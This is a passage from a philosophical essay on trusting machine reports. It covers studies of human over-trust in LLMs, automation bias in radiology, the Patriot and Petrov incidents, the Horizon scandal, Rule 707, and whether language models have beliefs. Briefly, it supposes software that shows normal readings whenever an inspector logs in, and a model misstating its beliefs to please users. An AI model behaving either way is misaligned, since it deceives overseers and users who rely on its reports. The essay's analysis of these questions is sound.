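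Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared three models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. The models are all now old. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities, which users don't normally see, and had the model explain its answers. Participants read each explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. In the main experiments, 301 people judged 40 answers each.

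The models' confidence was much better calibrated than the participants'. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by trusting the models too much. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Model and task | Model's own confidence | Participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
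| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Some of the excess trust may come from how the researchers chose the questions. To make each model's confidence cover the whole range, they included many questions that were hard for the models, which were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would expect higher accuracy. But hard questions don't explain why people were so much worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones.

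A second experiment varied the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, short ones had 24 to 34 words, and the rest were a bare sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." People trusted the long explanations more than the short ones, and the short ones more than the bare sentence. But the extra text did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare sentence.

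One likely reason is that the model wrote each explanation after choosing an answer. It could argue as fluently for a wrong answer as for a right one, so the length of an explanation didn't indicate whether the answer was right. Similarly, if the pumping station's software added four sentences about worn seals and falling pressure to "valve 3 is leaking", the operator might feel surer of the leak, even though those sentences came from the same pressure reading as the report.

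### "I am not sure"

The second experiment also varied how sure the model sounded. People were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident in those with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those with "I am sure". But the wording did not indicate whether an answer was correct, because the researchers had instructed the model to write all three versions whatever its actual confidence.

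To estimate the effect of honest hedging, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. People were then better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is a simulation, since no participant used a system that always hedged honestly, and people might respond differently once they had learned that a system's hedges were reliable.

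Honest hedging did not lead people to better answers of their own. On the multiple-choice questions, participants answered after seeing the model's answer, and they agreed with it 82 per cent of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the model on the same questions. Learning that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to someone who has no better answer. The operator is better off here because she can send a technician.

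Whether a hedge is in the first person also seems to matter. Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers contained first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Perhaps readers take "I'm not sure" to mean that this source may be wrong, and "It's not clear" to mean that the medical question is unsettled.

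A developer could misuse this result by putting "I'm not sure" in front of every report. Operators would then accept fewer false reports, but also fewer true ones. In Kim's study, people's accuracy rose, so the hedges helped on balance. At a station where 98 of every 100 reports are true, hedging every report would probably do more harm than good.

### Wrong readings for experts

Most of the people in these experiments knew little about the subject, so they had to judge the machine by its prose. Experts can examine the evidence themselves. Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when their own evidence contradicts it, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

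In the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion for breast cancer (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). The researchers chose a category to suggest for each mammogram but told the radiologists that the suggestions came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

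We can also use these figures to work out how much an expert's agreement should count as evidence for somebody else. Suppose a hospital manager knows only that a radiologist accepted the machine's suggestion. How much this should raise her confidence in the suggestion depends on Zalabardo's tracking ratio, with acceptance in place of belief. If the ratio is 1, as it was for the operator who believed every leak report, the manager learns nothing from the acceptance. The operator who believed reports only when the camera showed water had a ratio of 90, because she accepted 90 per cent of the true reports and 1 per cent of the false ones.

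The least experienced radiologists accepted 79.7 per cent of the correct suggestions and at most 80.2 per cent of the wrong ones, so the ratio of the two rates may have been as low as 1. It may have been higher, because the 80.2 per cent could include cases in which a radiologist rejected the wrong suggestion but chose another wrong category. For the most experienced group the ratio was at least 1.5. At a ratio of 1.5, a suggestion with an even chance of being right would have only a 60 per cent chance once a radiologist had accepted it.

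The radiologists had some reason to trust the system. A system that was right only 70 per cent of the time would have had about a 3 per cent chance of getting the first ten mammograms right, so anyone who had read those ten correctly could reasonably think this one was more accurate. It is also unusual, outside an experiment, for a system to make 12 errors in 40 cases straight after a perfect start. The study therefore shows how far a system's good record can lead experts away from what the mammograms show, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

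Training in the use of AI does not seem to remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI. Half the doctors could consult correct advice from a language model on every case. The other half could also consult advice, but it contained deliberate errors in three cases. Diagnostic scores averaged 84.9 per cent in the first group and 73.3 per cent in the second. Because no group worked without advice, the gap could reflect harm from the bad advice, help from the good advice, or both.

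Experts can also trust a machine too little. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave radiologists an AI system's predictions about chest X-rays and found that this did not reliably improve their diagnoses. On average the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the prediction and their reading as independent evidence, although both came from the same image. So when the prediction matched their reading they became too confident, and when it differed they were too slow to change their minds.

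### The Patriot battery and Stanislav Petrov

In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The operators sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide and no proper link to their headquarters.

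The operators had three reasons to believe the object was a missile: the software classified it as one, its silence seemed to confirm this, and it was coming towards them. But the software had used the object's flight path to classify it, so the path was not separate evidence. The silence was separate, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would also have been silent. The operators also needed some idea of how common missiles and silent friendly aircraft were, and coalition aircraft crossed that sky constantly. The British inquiry found that the software's criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just the threat known to exist in Iraq, and that the crew's training had not prepared them to recognise false alarms.

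An internalist could reasonably say that the operators were justified, or at least not to blame, given what they had been taught and how little time they had. A reliabilist would ask how often the same procedure would pick out real missiles in airspace full of friendly aircraft, and it probably would not do so often. Neither view settles whether they should have fired, since waiting could have killed them if the object had been a missile. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

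Twenty years earlier, on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty at a Soviet centre that watched for American missiles by satellite. The system reported one launch and then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

The fact that he was right does little to prove that his judgement was good, though people often tell the story that way. He would have had the same reasons that night if five missiles had been on their way. He said in interviews that he expected an American attack to involve far more than five missiles, that the satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The last reason was weak at first, because radar could not have detected the missiles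 until they came over the horizon.

The other reasons were better. Suppose the new system produced a false alarm like this one on 1 night in 1,000, and the chance of a real five-missile attack on any night was 1 in 100,000. Even if the system never missed an attack, a warning would be false about 99 times in 100. An attack was perhaps more likely than that in September 1983, a tense month in which Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner. If the chance of an attack was also 1 in 1,000, a warning would be as likely to be true as false. Petrov later put his own confidence at about fifty-fifty.

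If so, he did not know it was a false alarm, because he wasn't sure enough to believe it. He accepted it as a premise and reported it, which a person can do without believing it. That was reasonable at even odds, given what would have followed from the opposite mistake.

Petrov's main advantage over the Patriot crew was that he had a reason, independent of the machine, to doubt its report. He doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and the satellite software only counted launches. He would not have had that reason if the software had reported several hundred, so his rejection depended on what the report said. The Patriot operators had one independent check, and it gave the same result for a missile as for a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. They also had less time than Petrov and more to lose by waiting.

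### Machines as witnesses

Courts need rules about when a jury may hear a machine's report and who has to show that it is reliable, because they cannot leave acceptance entirely to individual judgement. *Machine Testimony* (Roth 2017) begins with Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado, whom American officers arrested near the Mexican border in 2003. He claimed he had been on the Mexican side. An officer had entered coordinates from a GPS device into Google Earth, which put a labelled tack on the map north of the border.

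His lawyers objected that the tack was hearsay, an out-of-court statement that a party offers as true. A federal appeals court agreed that a tack placed by hand would have been hearsay, but held that a machine's assertion is more like physical evidence. Prosecutors therefore only had to show that the tack was what they claimed it was.

Roth thinks this misses the problem, because the jury had to decide whether to believe the tack, much as it would a witness. A witness can lie, speak ambiguously, forget or misperceive. A machine has no character for dishonesty, but Roth describes comparable "black box dangers". Its program may be designed to produce falsehoods, its output may be imprecise or ambiguous, and it may analyse an event wrongly. At the pumping station, a contractor might write a program that shows normal pressure whenever an inspector logs in. A report of a "leak" might mean only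 that the pressure has fallen. Or the program might use the wrong scale for a new transducer, as it did when it reported 4 bar as 2.5.

On Roth's account, not all machine evidence has to be believed in this way. An email program only carries someone else's statement. But she holds that a pendulum clock and a program that interprets mixed DNA samples both make claims of their own, even though the DNA program needs far more scrutiny. Her distinction differs from the one between witnesses and instruments that Goldberg and others rely on, so she can treat the clock as an instrument and still ask what a jury would need to know before believing it.

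She also doubts that putting a person on the witness stand is enough. The designer and the operator each have some responsibility for a machine's claim, but neither is its only source. An expert who simply repeats a program's result can make jurors think someone has examined it when nobody has. The expert's acceptance then adds no more than the click of an operator who never looked at the floor.

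She would have lawmakers consider several safeguards rather than a general ban on risky machines: testing software before its use, letting the other side run it with different inputs before trial, disclosing its earlier outputs, and in some cases requiring further evidence. The aim is to give jurors the context they need to judge a particular machine's accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that this is a better aim than making jurors more suspicious in general, since a person can become more suspicious without getting better at telling true reports from false ones.

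### The English presumption and Horizon

In England, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party relying on computer evidence to show, before a court could hear it, that nobody had used the computer improperly and that it had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission. The courts then returned to the common-law presumption, described in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

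The presumption resembles Burge's entitlement, which lets people accept what they are told unless they have stronger reasons not to. In court, this works only if the person with a motive to raise doubts can find grounds for them, and in the Post Office cases that person usually couldn't.

Subpostmasters, who ran local Post Office branches, did their accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. Faults in Horizon made it appear that money was missing. Between 1999 and 2015, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from the system (Mayer Brown, 2025). Some went to prison, and some took their own lives. In May 2024 Parliament passed an Act to quash the convictions.

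A subpostmaster could see the figures on her own terminal, but not the records of known faults, which Fujitsu and the Post Office held. The presumption still required her to produce evidence that the system had gone wrong. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), one speaker argued that this had in effect reversed the criminal burden of proof in some cases.

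Even if Horizon had been right nearly all the time, that would not have justified the convictions. Suppose that out of a million sets of branch accounts, 500 are short because someone stole money, and the software shows a false shortfall in another 500. The software is then wrong about only 0.05 per cent of the accounts, but half the shortfalls it shows are false. If a prosecutor brings a case whenever the system shows a shortfall, every case comes from those 1,000 accounts, so the success rate over the whole million would mislead a jury.

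Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the presumption was based on incorrect conclusions by the Law Commission. The Commission had reasoned in 1997 that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by wrongly entered data. But a false shortfall in Horizon's accounts looked like theft rather than a computer error, and the subpostmaster had often entered everything correctly.

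The ministry has blamed the people involved more than the rule. In a statement quoted by BCS, the professional body for computing, it attributed the miscarriages of justice to "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence". This is partly right, because the presumption gives way to contrary evidence, and disclosure would have supplied some. A prosecutor willing to hide a fault might also have signed a false certificate under section 69. But the presumption let even an honest prosecutor win without seeing the fault records. If she had had to prove that the system was working, she would at least have had to ask for them.

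Reform has moved slowly. In a call for evidence that closed in April 2025, the ministry asked how to define computer evidence and suggested that ordinary messages might need different treatment from evidence that software itself generates, much as Roth distinguishes a conduit from a source. The presumption still applied in February 2026, when the Lords debated an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill (Amendment 61) that would have brought back section 69. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, supported the amendment in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) and argued that AI made it more important. Compensation for the scandal has continued separately, and Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal* that the government had paid more than £1.7 billion to 14,000 people by 30 September 2026. Lloyd also reports that the government has announced an investigation into software that branches used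 before Horizon.

### Rule 707

American federal courts test the reliability of expert witnesses under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. But a party might avoid the test by offering an AI system's output through someone who ran the system without knowing how it works. The proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. Output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person would have to help the jury, rest on sufficient data, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case.

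The first version, which the judiciary published for comment in August 2025, covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of simple instruments. The examples were thermometers and scales, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. A lawyers' association objected that the rule could still cover location data and security footage, which courts routinely admit. Other critics worried that the cost of technical experts would favour rich litigants.

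The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) responded with a narrower draft that covers only artificial intelligence. It would require a party to give notice and ordinarily to provide an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, a court could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

This draft takes something from both sides of the philosophical dispute. The demand for an explanation is close to what Sellars wanted, although it falls on the person who offers the report and not on the system. But under the committee's note, a court should usually exclude results that nobody can explain unless an expert can describe the system's training and show, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. A reliabilist could accept that exception. Under the note, judges should also ask whether the tests resembled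 the case at hand and whether the training data represented the relevant population, which are questions about the reference class.

The draft rule, now narrowed to AI, defines AI as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives set by people. Ordinary accounting software that adds up a branch's takings probably falls outside this definition, so Rule 707 might not help a federal court faced with a case like Horizon. The older phrase "machine-generated" would have fitted such software better, though the rule would still have applied only if the output amounted to expert testimony.

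The committee also recognised that the other side can't cross-examine a program, and suggested that judges consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. This is sound advice, but it might lower jurors' trust in good and bad evidence alike, as a hedge on every report would. The other side's test data would be more useful to jurors.

In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the new draft for comment yet. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. On 15 October the committee heard from experts in Boston. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the experts struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as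 "inching toward mothballing" the project.

### What an acceptance is worth

For years the Post Office, prosecutors and juries accepted Horizon's figures. Most of these people had no means of telling a false shortfall from a real one and would have accepted either just as readily, so their agreement was not evidence that the system worked. Acceptance of a report, however widespread, is evidence that the report is warranted only when it comes from people who can tell good reports from bad.

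A company can measure this ability in its own operators. Airports do something similar when they insert pictures of imaginary weapons into the X-ray images that security staff are checking. The water company could replay 100 old leak reports with their camera pictures and pressure readings, using 50 that technicians had found to be true and 50 they had found to be false. Suppose one operator accepts 48 of the true reports and 45 of the false ones, while another accepts 45 of the true reports and 3 of the false ones. At the station with the worn detector, where half of all leak reports are false, a report accepted by the first operator would have about a 52 per cent chance of being true, and one accepted by the second about 94 per cent. A manager who counted only missed leaks would still prefer the first operator, who missed 2 in the test while the second missed 5.

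## Does an AI system believe what it reports?

Replaying old reports would show the company which of its operators believe the right ones, but not whether the system believes its own reports. On most accounts, knowing something requires believing it, so a system without beliefs would not know about a leak no matter how often its reports were true. If Lackey is right about speakers like Bertha, the operator could still learn about the leak from the system.

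### The parrot that says "that's red"

A trainer can teach a parrot to say "that's red" when, and only when, it sees something red. Robert Brandom uses such a parrot to show that a reliable response need not be a belief. He compares the parrot with a piece of iron, which rusts in damp air but not in dry air. Nobody thinks the iron believes that the air is damp.

A child who says "that's red" can conclude that the thing is coloured, deny that it is green, and accept "it's scarlet" as a reason for what she said. A parrot trained to say "that's red" at red objects can't do any of this. If its trainer also taught it to say "that's green" at the same objects, it would say both without any sign of trouble. On Brandom's account, the parrot's words have no content for it to believe, because it doesn't use them in inference.

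The trainer could add "that's coloured" as a second response, but one more trained sound would hardly turn the first into a belief. Brandom thinks nobody can have just one concept, but he doesn't say how many inferential connections would be enough.

A large language model produces many of these connections. If the operator asks one what follows from a leak at valve 3, it may mention low pressure further down the line and water on the floor. If she tells it that the floor is dry, it may suggest checking the sensor. Emily Bender and colleagues called such models "stochastic parrots" in 2021 because they thought that training on text alone gives a model patterns of words without their meaning, which is a different complaint from Brandom's. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict words. A model that had learned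 some physics, for instance, would be better at continuing a physics textbook.

A system may produce the right sentences in the right order without inferring one from another. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, survey several standards for inference. Paul Boghossian's, among the strictest, requires the reasoner to take her premises to support her conclusion. A system without beliefs would automatically fail Boghossian's standard, which resembles Sellars's demand that a speaker recognise the authority of her own report. A looser standard requires the system to apply a general procedure whatever the subject matter. For example, the form of "If the pump is off, the line is quiet; the pump is off; so the line is quiet" works equally well for tax law.

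Some evidence suggests that models can meet the looser standard. Researchers trained a small network to trace variables through computer programs, and it developed a procedure that did not depend on the particular variables or values. In language models trained on ordinary text, however, other information in the model can override a general mechanism for syllogisms when the conclusion of a valid argument is false. People make the same mistake, and are also more willing to accept an invalid argument if they already believe its conclusion. So this failure alone does not show that a model is like the parrot.

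### What would count as believing a report?

Even if a model draws inferences, philosophers disagree about whether belief is a matter of behaviour or of what goes on inside.

On a dispositional account, to believe that valve 3 is leaking is to be disposed to behave as if it is. The station's software would have this belief if it reported the leak, lowered its forecast of the town's water supply and ordered a new seal, and would have done the equivalent in many other circumstances. A program that only printed "valve 3 is leaking" would, like the parrot, have just one of these dispositions. But what counts as behaving as if there is a leak depends on what the believer wants. An operator who hoped to bankrupt the company might believe the valve is leaking and leave it alone.

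Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson attribute beliefs and desires together, and hold that a system has them if they best explain its behaviour, whatever is going on inside it. If a parrot just makes one sound at red things, saying that it believes something is red and wants to tell us adds nothing to that description. But for a system that does many different things in pursuit of the same end, attributing beliefs and desires may be the only manageable way to predict what it will do next.

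Goldstein and Levinstein think language models give interpretationists behavior to explain. Coding agents divide a task into parts, write a plan, run tests and change the plan when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes a file contains an error and wants to fix it. Similarly, models in Kalai and colleagues' tests answered fewer questions when the penalty for errors was higher, as one would expect of something that wanted points and estimated its chances of being right.

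The evidence from games is harder to interpret. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues found that an early version of ChatGPT offered more if it had previously played the role of the person receiving offers. It may have learned something about the other player's position, or the earlier turns may have made generous text more likely.

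Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for caution. Users set an agent's goals, so its apparent desires may only restate its instructions. Its behaviour is also shaped by its original training, later training and the company's hidden instructions, among other sources, and these may not produce a single set of goals. They consider instability the most serious problem. Slightly rewording a prompt can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by different means. One reply is that every conversation creates a new agent with its own beliefs, but this leaves open which entity the believer would be. Another is that the model has stable beliefs but does not always say what it believes, perhaps because it wants to please the user.

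That second reply fits more easily with representationalism, the view of Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske. They hold that a belief is an internal state that represents something as being so and helps produce behaviour in the right way. The operator might insist that valve 3 must be leaking, and the program might then print "valve 3 is leaking" even though the internal state that normally varies with leaks still has the value it has when the valve is sound. A representationalist could conclude that the system believes the valve is sound, despite what it printed. An interpretationist would look at the rest of its behaviour, such as whether it lowered the forecast.

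Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) think we can attribute beliefs to chatbots without waiting for evidence about their internal states. People say that chatbots answer questions, and they mean it as literally as when they say it of one another. Cappelen and Dever argue that answering requires beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies saying that a chatbot answers also justifies saying that it has them. But people also say that a bank machine "thinks" a card has expired. The argument therefore needs a way to distinguish descriptions that imply beliefs and intentions from those that are only convenient, and the rival accounts of belief are attempts to find one.

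Grace Helton argues that a subject believes something only if it can change its mind in response to strong contrary evidence. This condition might seem to exclude language models, because a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model can still respond to evidence in its prompt. If an engineer pastes the technician's note about a dry valve into the prompt, the model's activations, the temporary values it computes from the prompt, will change, and its report may change too. On this view, the model could have beliefs in its activations even if what it stores in its weights is too rigid to count as belief.

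### Looking for a belief inside the network

Researchers look for internal representations with a probe, a small program trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could still predict from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, or about one square per board.

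A powerful enough probe might have computed the position itself from traces of the moves. So the researchers altered the activations for a square as if its piece had changed colour, and the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. The network was therefore using the information the probe had found. It also predicted moves well in a quarter of the game the researchers left out of its training, which memorisation alone would not explain.

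Later work suggests that Othello-GPT relies on a large collection of local rules, some of which conflict, rather than a compact procedure for tracking the board. Whether that counts against its having beliefs depends on how orderly a believer must be. Many people find their way around a town using a patchwork of landmarks and habits, and they still believe that the station is north of the river.

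Real language models also contain information about matters outside the text. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that probes could recover the approximate locations of cities and the dates of events from Llama 2 models' activations. For a representationalist this is a start, but a state can carry information without representing anything, as a thermometer's mercury does with temperature. Representation requires the possibility of error, so there must be something the state is supposed to indicate and can indicate wrongly.

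Millière and Buckner describe a way to look for such errors, which requires a theory of what an internal state is supposed to indicate. Suppose the station's program reports a leak at a sound valve. An engineer first checks whether the internal state that normally goes with leaks was present. If it was, she changes only that state, to the one for a sound valve. If the report then disappears and the forecast recovers, the program had probably misrepresented the valve, which is the nearest thing to a false belief. If the internal state was already correct, the error arose between that state and the sentence. A reliabilist would count the first error against the reliability of the system's beliefs, and the second only against its wording.

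If a stuck sensor gave a false reading, the system's internal state would wrongly indicate a leak, just as the operator would wrongly believe there was one. On this test, the error would not count against the system having beliefs.

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein (2024) set out four conditions that a model's internal state should meet to count as a belief. It should be mostly accurate and consistent with the model's other such states, researchers should be able to find it in the same way across topics, and the model should use it to produce its output. They concluded that existing measurement methods did not meet this standard.

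Consistency was a particular problem. Some researchers had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried such probes on the negations of the same statements, the probes did worse than chance. That could happen if the word "not" had no effect on a probe's output. A probe that classified 90 per cent of plain statements correctly would then classify only 10 per cent of their negations correctly. The probes may have been detecting something that often goes with truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found in an encyclopedia.

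These particular probes failed on models that are now old, and those models may have had a state that tracked truth which the probes didn't find. To establish that a model has such a state, a researcher would have to show that the same state responds correctly to "valve 3 is leaking", "valve 3 is not leaking" and "the seal on valve 3 is sound", and that changing it changes what the model then says and does.

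### How consistent must a believer be?

Computer scientists have often used a much weaker standard for knowledge. In 2019, Fabio Petroni and colleagues counted a language model as knowing a fact if it correctly completed a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". By this standard, a parrot that learned to say "Berlin" at the right moment would know the capital of Germany.

A stricter definition could require the model to accept what follows from the statement and reject what conflicts with it. A model that completed the sentence with "Berlin" would also have to deny that the capital is Munich and agree that the capital of Germany lies on the river Spree. Models have failed such tests. Lukas Berglund and colleagues described a "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" from its training text cannot answer questions that depend on "B is A". Some models that could solve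 advanced mathematics problems gave wrong answers to variations of the old trick question about whether a kilogram of metal weighs more than a kilogram of feathers.

The requirement must not be too strict, though. Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. A student can accept the axioms of arithmetic without believing all the theorems. A more reasonable requirement is that a believer accept the obvious consequences. Then a model could believe some things and not others. It might connect "valve 3 is leaking" with dozens of claims about pipes and water, but connect a sentence about an obscure treaty with almost nothing. If so, there may be no single answer to whether a system believes what it reports, and an engineer would have to examine the kind of report she cared about.

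Millière and Buckner warn against treating each failure as proof that an ability is missing. Psychologists distinguish competence from performance, since someone who can add may still get a sum wrong when tired. A model may also succeed without the competence, by solving a puzzle whose answer was in its training text. The written reasoning that many newer models produce before they answer isn't conclusive evidence of ability either. In some studies, the validity of the steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was right, and models trained on nonsensical steps sometimes did better.

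### Next-word prediction and rational choice

Simon Goldstein also argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* (2024) that a system that works by predicting the next word cannot satisfy the axioms of rational choice. These include the rules of probability and the requirement that preferences be transitive (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C).

An agent that breaks the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, which philosophers call a Dutch book. Suppose a model, asked in separate prompts, gives a 70 per cent probability that valve 3 is leaking and a 50 per cent probability that it isn't. It should then be willing to pay 70p for a bet that returns £1 if the valve is leaking, and 50p for one that returns £1 if it isn't. Together the bets cost £1.20 and return £1 whether or not the valve is leaking.

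Intransitive preferences allow a similar trick. Suppose the model would choose a new seal over a patch, a new valve over a new seal, and a patch over a new valve. If it will pay £1 for each swap it prefers, it can start with a patch, make three swaps, and have paid £3 to end up with the same patch.

Goldstein thinks next-word predictors must be open to such exploitation because the most likely description of a choice, given a prompt, is not the same as the most valuable choice. For example, manuals might recommend the seal over the patch, sales brochures might recommend the valve over the seal, and customers' complaints about cost might favor the patch over the valve. A predictor that followed the relevant text each time would make circular choices.

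Goldstein's argument explains well why we should not expect consistent choices from a system trained only on what people have written. The claim that such a system can *never* choose consistently is harder to accept. If all the training text recorded the choices of one perfectly consistent person, the most likely next word would be the consistent choice. Companies also train models further with rewards for good answers, which moves the probabilities away from what people usually write. Someone who argues that a model was trained to predict words, so predicting words is all it does, commits what Millière and Buckner call the "redescription fallacy." Goldstein's argument does not simply commit this fallacy, because it is about how a model selects its output, but it depends on the assumption that the probabilities still follow ordinary text.

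Even if he is right, belief does not require ideal rationality. Experiments since the 1970s have shown that people's preferences between gambles can reverse depending on how the experimenter asks about them. People can lose money as a result, but they still have beliefs. The argument has most force against an interpretationist, who can say what a system believes and wants only if its choices are coherent enough. How coherent they must be remains unclear for people as well as for AI systems.

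### Confusing what someone believes with what is true

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested whether language models can distinguish belief from fact. In one task, the user states a belief and asks whether she holds it. If the operator writes, "I believe that valve 3 is sound. Do I believe that valve 3 is sound?", the right answer is yes, even if the valve is leaking. The 15 models were right 92.1 per cent of the time when the stated belief was true, but only 54.4 per cent when it was false. When the belief belonged to somebody else, they were right 80.7 per cent of the time.

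The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. On first-person beliefs, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2 per cent when the belief was true to 64.4 per cent when it was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent. On false beliefs, newer models averaged 62.6 per cent in the first person and 95 per cent in the third person, while older models averaged 52.5 and 79 per cent. The newer models are GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and later ones, so these figures describe systems that companies have since replaced several times.

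When a user stated a false belief, many models corrected it instead of acknowledging that she held it. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* summarises the finding as nearly the opposite, a failure to correct false beliefs.

The newer models almost always recognised a false belief when it was someone else's, so they could apparently tell belief from fact. Developers train assistants to correct users' mistakes, and a model might treat a question about the user's own false belief as an invitation to correct it. That would still be a fault, because a doctor who asks a patient what she thinks is wrong with her needs a record of her answer, including the mistakes. But the fault would be in how the model responded to the question rather than in its grasp of what belief is.

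These results don't settle whether the models themselves have beliefs. Small children often fail tests that require them to attribute a false belief to somebody else, and few people conclude that they believe nothing. Davidson, however, held that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, including the idea that a belief can be mistaken. On his view, the models' scores for other people's beliefs matter more than their scores for the user's, and the newer models' 95 per cent is evidence in favour of their having beliefs.

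### Knowledge without full belief

Roman Krzanowski and Izabela Lipińska argue that language models do not meet the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. When a model's report is true, the missing condition must be belief or justification. Someone who accepts this could conclude that the models know nothing, or could look for a kind of knowledge with weaker conditions.

Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul took the second approach in *From Task Structures to World Models* (2024). They credit language models with "instrumental knowledge". A model gains this knowledge by using next-word generation as an instrument, and shows it in the range of tasks it can do. They contrast it with the "worldly knowledge" of people, whose minds contain structured models of objects and causes. A language model may also recover some worldly knowledge if representing part of the world helps with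 its tasks enough to justify the resources it takes.

At the station, a model that only had to put leak alarms into words might need only a link between low pressure and the word "leak". A model that also had to predict what would happen if someone closed valve 5 would do better with something like a map of the pipes. Both would have instrumental knowledge, but the second would have more worldly knowledge. The engineer could tell which model she had by asking about valves that the training examples never mentioned together.

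One may object that an instrument serves somebody's ends, in this case those of the developers and operators, and that a telescope doesn't know about Jupiter's moons. Yildirim and Paul can answer that they define instrumental knowledge by what the system can do, so the system need not have ends of its own. But then the parrot might have a little instrumental knowledge, since it can pick out red things, and "knowledge" no longer marks the difference that Brandom wanted to explain. The concept is useful for comparing systems with one another, but less useful to an operator who wants to know whether the program is in a position to tell her anything.

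David Chalmers (2025) suggests looking for "generalized" propositional attitudes, states that share some but not all features of human beliefs or desires. An engineer could then study which claims a system treats as true, and how it uses them, before anyone decided whether those states count as beliefs. This might be enough for the theories of warrant. A reliabilist needs some state that a process can produce correctly or incorrectly, and a state that guides the forecast, the report and the order for a new seal could meet that requirement.

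### Is the report an assertion?

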